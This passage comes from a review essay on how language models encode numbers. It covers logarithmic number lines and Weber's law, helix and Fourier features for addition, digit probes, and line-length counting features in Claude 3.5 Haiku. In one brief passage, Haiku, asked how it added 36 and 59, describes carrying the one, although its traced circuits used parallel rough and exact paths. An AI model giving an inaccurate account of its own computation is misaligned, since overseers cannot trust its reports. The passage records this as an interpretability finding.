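Principal component analysis gave a β below 1 for Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-2 Large, and close to 1 for Mistral. The other models spaced the numbers more evenly. Most of the lines kept the numbers in order, with ρ above 0.9. AlquBoj and colleagues concluded that language models may compress large numbers, much as people do.

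Their control condition makes this less certain. They gave the same models random strings of letters and used each string's length as its magnitude. The scores below come from partial least squares at the best-fitting layer.

| Model | Order (ρ), numbers | Order (ρ), letters | Spacing (β), numbers | Spacing (β), letters | R², numbers | R², letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
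| Pythia 2.8B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 4.65 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 2.62 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 14.87 | 1.62 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.93 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

AlquBoj and colleagues emphasise the last two columns. One direction explained much more about the numbers than about the letters in every model, so numbers seem to lie closer to a single line. But the letter strings were ordered about as well as the numbers, and their spacing was more compressed in all six models. Random letters have a length but no magnitude, so neither good ordering nor compression is specific to quantity. Longer numerals also stand for larger numbers, so a direction that tracked only length would put 7, 42 and 1234 in the right order.

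The table also shows that the two projection methods give different results. The spacing of numbers was less compressed on the lines that partial least squares found, and in Mistral it was far from logarithmic. AlquBoj and colleagues explain that this method distorts the model's own spacing by pulling it towards that of the target values. This is plausible, but principal component analysis also has a weakness, because the direction of greatest variation might reflect the length of the numeral.

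In a second experiment, the researchers asked two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries, then looked for a line in the hidden state at the question mark. Llama 3.1 8B kept birth years in fairly good order (ρ = 0.84), but the 1-billion-parameter model did not (0.03). The order of populations was mediocre in both models (0.63 and 0.62), although a logarithmic scale would be most useful there because populations range from thousands to more than a billion.

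### Logarithmic distances and actual comparisons

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) avoided choosing a projection by comparing whole sets of distances. Cacioli measured the distance between the hidden states for every pair among 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and did the same for durations from one second to one year and lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Testing these three kinds of magnitude in the upper 16 layers of each model gave 96 cases.

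In all 96 cases, the distances matched the differences between the numbers' logarithms better than the differences between the numbers themselves. Correlations with the logarithmic scale ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 with an evenly spaced scale. The logarithmic scale also fit better in a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, though the correlations were somewhat lower.

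An evenly spaced scale was a weak alternative to test against, though. Twenty of the 26 numbers were 100 or less. On an even scale from 1 to 1,000, the distance between 1 and 9 is less than a thirtieth of the distance between 700 and 1,000, so the vectors for 1 and 9 should be almost the same. Any model that clearly separates single digits will contradict this prediction. Cacioli acknowledges that the method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth kinds of compression.

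The controls are more persuasive than the 96 wins. Magnitude on a logarithmic scale accounted for 55–63% of the variation in the distances, and the number of digits accounted for 8–15%, so length contributes but does not explain most of the pattern. Cacioli's other experiments, on the jumps at 10 and 100, are also consistent with this. The Weber study also compared the numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings and had little to do with how common they were, so frequency alone doesn't spread words out along a line.

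Cacioli tested whether the compressed scale affects models' behavior by asking them to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The test was meant to estimate each model's Weber fraction, the relative difference it needs to tell two quantities apart reliably. People's Weber fractions are usually between 0.10 and 0.25.

| Model | Correct answers, unlike formats | Weber fraction | 95% confidence interval |
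|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | not stated |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

Llama's fraction is in the human range. Mistral's is outside it, and Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio. Cacioli later added Qwen, whose fraction is in the human range but has an interval so wide that it barely constrains the value.

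Even Llama matches people less closely than the single figure suggests. Its accuracy rose from 75% when one quantity was 1.05 times the other to 89% when it was three times as large. On the usual assumptions about noise, a person who needs a 20% difference to be right three times out of four would get about 57% right at a ratio of 1.05 and make almost no mistakes at a ratio of three. Llama's accuracy therefore changes much less with the ratio than a person's would. Its 11% error rate at a ratio of three looks more like occasional trouble working out an expression such as "three dozen" than a blurred sense of size. With plain numerals, Llama was right 99.9% of the time, too often for its accuracy to show a ratio effect.

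When Mistral was tested in the same format but with plain numerals, such as a choice between 47 and 83, it scored 50% because it chose answers by their position. Cacioli takes this as evidence that Mistral represents magnitude but can't use it to compare numbers. Yet in a later part of the study, where the prompts were worded differently, both models compared numerals with at least 97% accuracy. The failure probably has more to do with how Mistral handles one type of question than with its number line.

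Both models performed at chance when comparing durations or lengths, although the distances between their hidden states were logarithmic for these as well. The questions mixed units, for example a year and 200 days, and the vectors for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were not particularly close. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test in a single unit if this happened but did not, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing magnitudes.

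Models' accuracy also depends on distance when they have to recall magnitudes. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested 22 models, including versions of Qwen3 and gpt-oss, on items ordered along five dimensions, including city population. When the models relied on what they had learned in training, they were more accurate for items six steps apart than for neighbours in 82 of 110 combinations of model and dimension. When the prompt supplied the order instead, 15 of the 22 models were less accurate at six steps. Language models therefore don't show a distance effect in every comparison, and the effect seems to occur when they use magnitudes they have stored.

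### Which layers matter

Cacioli also tested whether the logarithmic scale affects comparisons, using the same kind of intervention as in the study of the jump at 10. This time, Cacioli pushed along the direction that best tracked magnitude and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

| | Change relative to random directions |
|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 4.1 times |
| Llama, layer 23 (strongest logarithmic pattern) | 1.2 times |
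| Mistral, layer 13 | 2.9 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 (strongest logarithmic pattern) | 2.3 times |

In Llama, pushing activations along the direction changed probabilities by an average of only 2.8 percentage points at layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, and had almost no effect at the later layer where the pattern was clearest. The difference between the early and late layers was much smaller in Mistral. In both models, though, larger pushes had steadily larger effects at the early layer but not at the late one.

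Cacioli suggests that early layers hold magnitude in a form that the model uses for the comparison, while later layers arrange it to help predict the text that comes next. But the probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so many different directions would have fitted perfectly. The later layers may use magnitude along a direction that the probe didn't find, or in a way that no single direction captures.

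El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues had more success with a related method in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*. They asked models questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi, and used partial least squares to find a small set of directions that encoded the birth years. Changing the hidden states along those directions changed the models' answers. So models use at least some of the ordered directions found by projection, though researchers have to establish this case by case.

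### Where the compression could come from

Frequency offers an explanation of how text could produce a logarithmic line. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli counted about six million integers from 1 to 1,000 and found that their frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. A theory called efficient coding, which neuroscientists developed for the senses, holds that a system with limited capacity should represent common values more finely than rare ones. Suppose it gives each number an amount of space in proportion to its frequency, and suppose for simplicity that the frequency is 1/n. The position of n on the line is then

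1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

which is a logarithmic number line. With the exponent that Cacioli measured, the sum grows roughly like n^0.23 instead. Each tenfold increase then takes up about 1.7 times as much of the line as the one before, where a logarithmic line would give them equal shares and an evenly spaced line would make each ten times as long. Cacioli considers this close enough to logarithmic for the theory to apply.

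If the explanation is right, models whose training text contains more large numbers should have less compressed lines. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four training corpora and measured the spacing of numbers in nine models trained on them. They found the predicted correlation, but it includes only four distinct values for number frequency, because models trained on the same corpus share the same frequencies. Other differences between the corpora could explain the correlation.

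Awad and colleagues also found that models with less compressed, and so less human-like, lines were better at comparing numbers. This counts against treating a human-like line as a sign of good number representation.

The frequency account doesn't explain why people write small numbers so much more often than large ones. Rinaldi and Marelli (2020), in *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*, found that in a wide range of languages, the way people use number words depends on the ratio between the numbers. They attribute this to the approximate number system, which they think shapes what people write as well as what they perceive. *The compositional nature of number concepts* describes earlier research that reached a similar conclusion. Across languages, the frequency of number words falls roughly as 1/n², with peaks at round numbers. Sampling, notation and the environment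 only partly explain this pattern, so the researchers concluded that how the human mind organises numbers must contribute too.

A language model could learn a number line from text because the people who wrote the text have one. In that case, built-in circuitry would still be necessary in the writers' brains, and the model would learn its effects through their text. Shah and colleagues' hypothesis that the number line is latent in text would be correct, but it would not be a reason to doubt that the brain supplies the line.

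Researchers could distinguish between some of these possibilities by training small models on altered text in which large numbers occur as often as small ones, much as Krajcsi's group changed the frequencies of unfamiliar characters for their students. If the compression disappeared, frequency would be the cause; otherwise, the compression would have to come from the contexts in which people use numbers. Cacioli lists this kind of training as a missing step.

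*Probing Representations of Numbers in Vision and Language Models* found that models trained on both images and text process small numbers differently from large ones, as biological systems do. But language still contributed strongly to how these models arranged numbers, which the paper describes as a difference from biological systems.

### The same order in different places

In their 2023 study, Shah, Varma and colleagues measured each number in isolation. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences that called for different kinds of knowledge, such as "I have a total of 3 apples", "The number after two is three" and "Example of prime value is 5". They tested BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and a version of Qwen2.5 with further training on mathematics, and took most of their measurements from layers about three quarters of the way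 through each model.

Numerals and number words occupied separate regions of the models' vector space, but the numbers were arranged in the same order in both. This agrees with what *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* found in the small model ALBERT. It is also a little like the triple-code model of the brain, except that Hu and colleagues did not find a third code shared by both formats.

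The numbers 1 to 9 formed nearly the same shape in different kinds of sentence, such as those using "one more than" and those using "a total of". To compare the shapes, Hu and colleagues used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and resizes one set of points until it fits another as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. The mismatch between kinds of sentence averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers.

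The models represented numbers in different directions for different kinds of sentence. In the mathematical Qwen model, the main directions for one kind of sentence usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. The highest figures, 36% to 42%, were for sentences about the number before and the number after. Yet when Hu and colleagues looked for matching linear combinations of the vectors from two kinds of sentence, the correlations were typically 0.80 to 0.90. They conclude that the model keeps one set of relations between numbers and moves it into a different subspace for each task, so that the tasks interfere less.

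The correlations are the less secure part of this result. Each kind of sentence had only five examples for each of nine numbers, and a method that may combine many components can by chance find high correlations in so few points. Hu and colleagues report a shuffled baseline for the Procrustes analysis but not for these correlations.

Hu and colleagues also looked for directions that separate odd from even numbers and primes from composites. The odd-even direction was at 88.8° to the magnitude direction, and the prime-composite direction was at 68.8°. They take an angle close to 90° as a sign of orderly design in the representation, because it means that a model can read one property without disturbing the other. But the choice of numbers almost guarantees that result. From 1 to 9, the odd and even numbers both average 5, so the two groups don't differ in average magnitude. The primes (2,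 3, 5 and 7) average 4.25 and the composites (4, 6, 8 and 9) average 6.75, which would tilt the prime-composite direction towards magnitude in any system that represents both properties. One would expect these angles if the model represents each property reasonably well, so they are little evidence of anything more.

The distance and ratio effects appeared in nearly all contexts in both models that Hu and colleagues present in detail. The size effect was stable in BERT but not in the mathematical Qwen model, where it appeared with "bigger than" and "the number after" but not with "lower than" and "the number before". This variation suggests that a more capable model adapts its arrangement of numbers to the sentence, which a single fixed number line would not do. It can't be read as a simple loss of compression, because Hu and colleagues measured the size effect in much the same way as the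 2023 study.

### Counting the characters in a line

All these experiments gave models numerals, number words or phrases containing numbers. A model may also have to track a quantity that nobody has written down, which is closer to what monkeys and people do when they judge how many dots are in a set. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied such a case in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

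Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters are already in the line, although tokens don't come with a character count. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the line has 42, and the next word would be "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should predict a line break instead. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Haiku makes this prediction.

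1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the character count. They multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by about four, the average length of a token, and correct for longer or shorter ones.
2. Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines. They rotate one representation against the other so that the two line up when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the end is near.
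3. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't.

To see how Haiku represents the character count, Gurnee and colleagues broke its hidden states down into features, directions that each become active in particular circumstances. Ten features responded to the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider as the count increased. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features with place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. They compare the features for the number of characters remaining with boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall. The widening ranges also resemble the tuning curves of the number neurons that Nieder and Miller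 recorded in monkeys.

This is the closest parallel to biology in any of these studies, and unlike most of the others, it has strong causal evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that carry the count, Haiku's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the count in the aluminium example with the average representation of a different count, Haiku's prediction about whether to break the line changed. They also produced something like a visual illusion with the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. These characters drew the attention of the counting heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction.

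However, the wider ranges at higher counts may have a simpler cause than the frequency of numbers. An estimate built from average token lengths becomes less certain as the line gets longer because the errors accumulate, so a feature for 120 characters would have to tolerate more error than one for 20. Something similar could happen when a brain estimates the size of a large set, even if the two systems count in different ways.

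Other models also learn to track line length if their training data allow it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families of open models on text with lines of 150 characters. GPT-2 predicted at most 20% of the line breaks, even in its largest version, while a much smaller Pythia model predicted 64% and the Gemma 2 models 71% to 78%. T-Tech attributes the gap to training data rather than size. It found features tuned to particular positions in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and less clear ones in GPT-2. The layer where the count was easiest to read ranged from 3 to 18, depending on the model.

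*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed the process in a small transformer trained only to predict line breaks. An ordered curve representing the character count emerged as the model began to place the breaks accurately. Removing the relevant dimensions had no effect early in training, but the effect grew as the curve formed. These experiments support the claim that training on text can produce an ordered representation of quantity without any circuitry designed for it.

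In Haiku, the average vectors for counts of 1 to 150 characters follow a twisting curve through six dimensions rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe can read the count from the hidden states with an R² of 0.985. Along this curve, the similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, drops below zero, and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a straight line would work badly because the model needs a minimum gap between neighbouring counts to tell them apart, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. A curve can keep all the vectors about the same length and still separate 41 from 42. It also lets the model compare the count with the line width by rotation, which is impossible in one dimension. A probe or a projection onto one axis will miss the curve, because it finds a number line wherever the values can be put in order.

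## The view that language models learn an exact number code unlike the brain's

A compressed number line is poorly suited to addition. If a model puts each number n at ln n, adding the positions of 36 and 59 gives ln 36 + ln 59 = ln 2124, which is the position of their product, not their sum, 95. The model could convert the positions back to ordinary values before adding, but the conversion would magnify small errors for large numbers. On a logarithmic line, 95 and 96 are only about 0.01 apart, so an error of 0.02 would turn 95 into about 97, though it would barely change 1.

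Numbers in a language model can look evenly spaced along a line even when their positions are too imprecise for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a straight line to the vectors for 0 to 99 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The fit looked almost perfect, with an R² of 0.997. But when they added pairs of numbers using their positions on the line, the result landed nearest to the right answer's position less than 20% of the time for answers below 100. GPT-J itself gets more than 80% of these sums right.

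The line did so badly because its errors are too large for exact addition. With an R² of 0.997 over this range, the typical error is still about 1.6 for each number, or about 2.2 for the sum of two. The estimated sum has to be within 0.5 of the true one to give the exact answer, which would happen roughly 18% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. So GPT-J must use something more precise than a line.

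### Adding with dials

Periodic features could supply the precision. A feature with period 10 works like a dial with ten positions, where each unit turns the hand by 36°, so 6, 36 and 96 all point the same way. A model can store the angle as its sine and cosine. On this dial, 95 and 96 are as far apart as 1 and 2, and an error has to exceed 18° before it changes the last digit. Because 5 and 95 share a position, the model also needs a rough measure of size to tell them apart.

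Kantamneni and Tegmark combine the two in one formula:

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the hidden state for the number a, and the matrix C gives each of the nine entries its own direction in the model's vectors. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix because, with a single period, successive numbers would wind around a straight line like the coils of a spring.

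To add two numbers, a model can turn each dial by the first number and then by the second. For 36 + 59, the dials end up here:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | about 95 |

The last dial could give the whole answer on its own, but its positions are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would give the wrong answer. It can be less accurate if it only has to give a rough range. A total that lies between 88 and 97 and ends in 5 must be 95.

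### Reading and flipping single digits

Models' mistakes were an early sign of an exact number code. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, such as 823 or 633 instead of 833. A model that added on a noisy number line would usually miss by less, answering 831 or 834. With between four and eight numbers to add, about 80% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit.

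They also asked the model to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. It got 6% of pairs wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A human-like distance effect would have made the pairs that differed in the hundreds the easiest.

Levy and Geva looked for the digits inside the model by training a probe for each digit to read its value as an angle on a ten-position dial. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200. From layer 3 onwards, the probes got every digit right for an average of 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for other number bases typically scored below 20%, though those for base 5 did better. A probe that placed all 2,000 values on one large dial was right less than 1% of the time.

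A digit code is to be expected in Mistral, which processes numerals one digit at a time, but is more surprising in Llama, which doesn't. Such a code would help explain why the models that Marjieh's group tested rated numbers with shared digits as similar, because the codes for 785 and 685, for example, would match on two of three digits.

Levy and Geva trained their digit probes for Llama only on numerals, but the probes also partly worked on number words. At the best layer, the probes correctly decoded 69% of the words from "zero" to "fifty". Numerals and number words therefore seem to share some of the code, even if they occupy separate regions.

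The causal evidence is weaker. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the hidden state along the two directions for one digit. This should move the digit five places around the circle of ten digits, so reversing the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The model gave the intended answer 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A comparable intervention along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. But Levy and Geva had to multiply the change by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. The directions affect the answer, though the low success rate suggests that Llama also represents the number in other ways.

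### Removing the fast or the slow waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found clearer evidence that a model uses periodic features. They further trained GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.7% of new questions correctly.

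The model's provisional answer, read off after each layer, was rarely exact between layers 20 and 30 but was often within 10 of the right number. Later layers narrowed it down. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the one in layer 45 gave higher scores to numbers with the right last digit.

Zhou and colleagues then split the output of every layer into waves across the possible answers. They removed either the slow waves, which can only indicate rough size, or the fast waves, which have periods of up to about 10. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

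| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without fast waves in attention, its answers were off by less than 6. The model thus needs both a rough total and an exact remainder, which it computes in partly different components.

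The periodic features came from the original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network only on additions, starting from random weights, it developed no such features. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one, so a model can add small numbers fairly accurately by approximation. GPT-2, a much smaller model, reached only 54% when trained the same way. When they gave it the number embeddings from a text-trained model and kept those fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

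### The helix in three models

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models that had no extra training on arithmetic. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

To test whether the models use the helix, they gave GPT-J sums with a wrong first number and patched in a hidden state for the correct one. At the best layer, the real hidden state raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. The hidden state computed from the nine-entry formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a polynomial of similar complexity raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Deleting the helix directions from the hidden state did about as much damage as deleting all of it.

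They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. The third step involves adding two angles, which requires something like the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and they could not find where the model does these multiplications. They found that the helix for the sum emerges in these layers and affects the answer, but other methods of adding could also produce that result. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models,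 so the theory fits Llama 3.1 least well, even though it is the most accurate of the three at addition.

GPT-J's errors fit the theory. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Failing to carry the one doesn't seem to explain this, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units added up to more than ten. Instead, the model seems to get the last digit right but the size wrong.

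### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers found a similar division of labour in a commercial model in 2025. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces a model's MLPs with a more readable component trained to imitate them, which lets the researchers follow how features influence one another on a single prompt.

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths in parallel. On the rough path, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for totals near 92. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for totals ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

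The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year that ends in 5. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that handles 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

The exact path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which doesn't require rotation. A feature for numbers ending in 6 is still periodic, since it responds to every tenth number. So the evidence from Haiku supports the general idea that models combine a rough total with an exact last digit, but not the more specific claim that they add by rotation.

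### Periodic patterns that a probe cannot read

Fu and colleagues asked how common periodic patterns are and whether finding one shows that a model has learned anything useful about numbers. They split the number embeddings of many systems into waves and looked for spikes, or periods that stand out from their neighbours. Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 appeared in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in newer models with other architectures, such as Mamba and Kimi-Linear, and in the classical word embeddings GloVe and FastText. They appeared even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

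The second test was whether a linear probe could use a number's embedding to predict its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. For a controlled comparison, Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. All the networks had the spikes, but the probes' success varied widely. In the table, a score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| System | Score for the last digit |
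|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent network) | 78 |
| Mamba-2 (a newer recurrent network) | 77 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |
| word2vec | 29 |
| Word vectors from co-occurrence counts | 27 |
| LSTM | about 0 |
| Frequency of each number | about 0 |

Fu and colleagues also proved that a strong periodic pattern does not guarantee a readable remainder. Their proof places each number on a line, at a position that depends on its last digit and how many complete tens it contains. If the position is the last digit plus 0.001 for each ten, then 37 sits at 7.003, and all numbers up to 997 that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1. A linear classifier can then read the last digit by cutting the line into ten stretches, one for each digit.

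Now suppose each ten adds 20 to a number's position instead. Then 0 to 9 sit at 0 to 9, 10 to 19 sit at 20 to 29, and 37 sits at 67. The pattern with period 10 is as strong as before, because its strength depends only on the average position of the numbers with each last digit, and these averages are still one unit apart. But the last digits now run from 0 to 9 over and over along the line. A linear classifier can still divide the line into only ten stretches, so it gets at most 109 of the numbers from 0 to 999 right, compared with 100 for guessing.

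The theorem also states that a linear probe can't beat chance when the periodic pattern is completely absent, which is slightly too strong. Suppose a model places the numbers 0, 2 and 4 at position 0, and 1, 3 and 5 at positions −1, −1 and 2. Both groups have an average position of 0, but a probe that labels every number positioned above 1 as odd is right for four of the six. This doesn't affect the example with tens, which explains the LSTM result, where other differences between numbers with the same last digit swamped the periodic pattern. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as transformers do, reduced the problem.

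The training text mattered as well. Fu and colleagues altered it in several ways and trained a new transformer on each version.

| Change to the training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| Model sees at most eight numbers together | 77 |
| Model sees at most 64 tokens together | 72 |
| Model sees one number at a time | 45 |
| Model sees two tokens at a time | 41 |
| Numbers come from other documents, in their original order | 29 |
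| Random numbers with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The spikes survived every change, including the last, so the frequency of each number alone can produce them. To learn readable remainders, a model needs information about which words and other numbers appear with each number.

Models can also learn remainders from arithmetic, depending on the tokeniser. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition, with a token for every number up to 999. For sums with up to nine digits, a model has to produce the answer in groups of three digits. If the last groups are 700 and 800, the last group of the answer is 500, the remainder after dividing 1,500 by 1,000. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, it helps the model to track the remainders for those numbers too, and probes recovered them almost perfectly. When every sum fitted into one token, the probes stayed near chance.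 In base 15, the probes recovered the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead, so the periods depend on how people write numbers.

The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, had a smaller effect on models trained on text. The transformer scored 85 with a recent optimiser called Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW, but Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW. For additions that fit into single tokens, the optimiser and the random starting point could determine whether the model learned to add new pairs of numbers at all.

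In eight published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 all scored above 98. Remainders after division by 7 are harder, because a number's last digits don't reveal whether it is divisible by 7. Most of the models scored near chance on these, but DeepSeek-V3, the largest, scored 84, so its embeddings must contain information beyond the digits that a probe can read.

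These results weaken any argument that rests on spikes alone, because word embeddings that can't do arithmetic also have spikes. They weaken the work on GPT-2-XL and GPT-J less, because researchers there removed or replaced the periodic features and the models' answers changed.

### Rules of thumb or an algorithm

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models don't add by any single method. They examined Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations, and studied Llama 3 8B in the most detail. In that model, they found a circuit that accounts for 96% of its performance on these problems. Within the circuit, about 200 MLP neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the performance.

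Each of these neurons seemed to follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division. The model answers 158 because enough neurons raise that number's score, although none of them singles it out. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into rules of this kind and call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

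Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied. Accuracy on other problems fell less. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules fitted the problem, brought accuracy close to zero. This was true from the earliest training checkpoint tested, so the rules do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

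Much of this is compatible with the helix. A neuron that responds to even results could be using the helix's component with period 2, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be using the component that tracks size. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves. Replacing the real inputs with these approximations preserved about 75% of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

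The remaining disagreement is about whether the neurons together carry out a single algorithm, which would work for any pair of numbers, or a collection of rules, which might leave gaps. Nikankin and colleagues looked for gaps and found that the problems Llama got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than the ones it got right. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave the right answer somewhat less support, which could also happen in a noisy algorithm. They based their categories on patterns that people could recognise and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap exceeded 60%, so a neuron that contributed to a rotation could easily have ended up in one of these categories. For now, the evidence that models combine rough size with exact remainders is much better than the evidence for any particular way of combining them.

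### Why other studies found a logarithmic line

Researchers have found periodic features in some of the same model families where others found logarithmic spacing. The choice of numbers partly explains this. Cacioli's study of Weber's law used 26 numbers, and 16 of the 17 above 9 end in 0. Those 16 numbers all have the same position in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, so the distances between them could not reveal a code for the last digit. Cacioli had planned a separate search for periodic patterns in case the other models fitted the data badly, but they fitted well enough that Cacioli never ran the search.

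The measurements also depend on different directions in the vectors. A similarity matrix combines all directions, so it mostly reflects those along which numbers vary most. In GPT-J, the slow waves were generally larger than the fast ones, and the distance between the vectors for two numbers below 100 kept growing with the gap between the numbers, though more slowly than the gap. A similarity matrix would therefore make such a model seem to represent mainly size, but a probe for the last digit can pick out a few directions that contribute little to overall similarity.

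The studies also used different tasks. Cacioli studied numbers in neutral sentences such as "The number 30 is a quantity", while Kantamneni and Tegmark studied them in sums. When they asked GPT-J to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, the helix restored the right answer no better than a smooth polynomial did. Periodic features seem to matter most when the last digit affects the answer.

A perfect helix can't produce the logarithmic line by itself, because 1 and 2 are exactly as far apart on it as 98 and 99. Either its straight part bends as numbers grow, or models also have other directions in which small numbers are further apart than large ones. GPT-J's vectors change abruptly at 100, so a helix fitted to numbers below 100 may also be weak evidence about the wider range that Cacioli tested.

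### Whether the brain has a similar code

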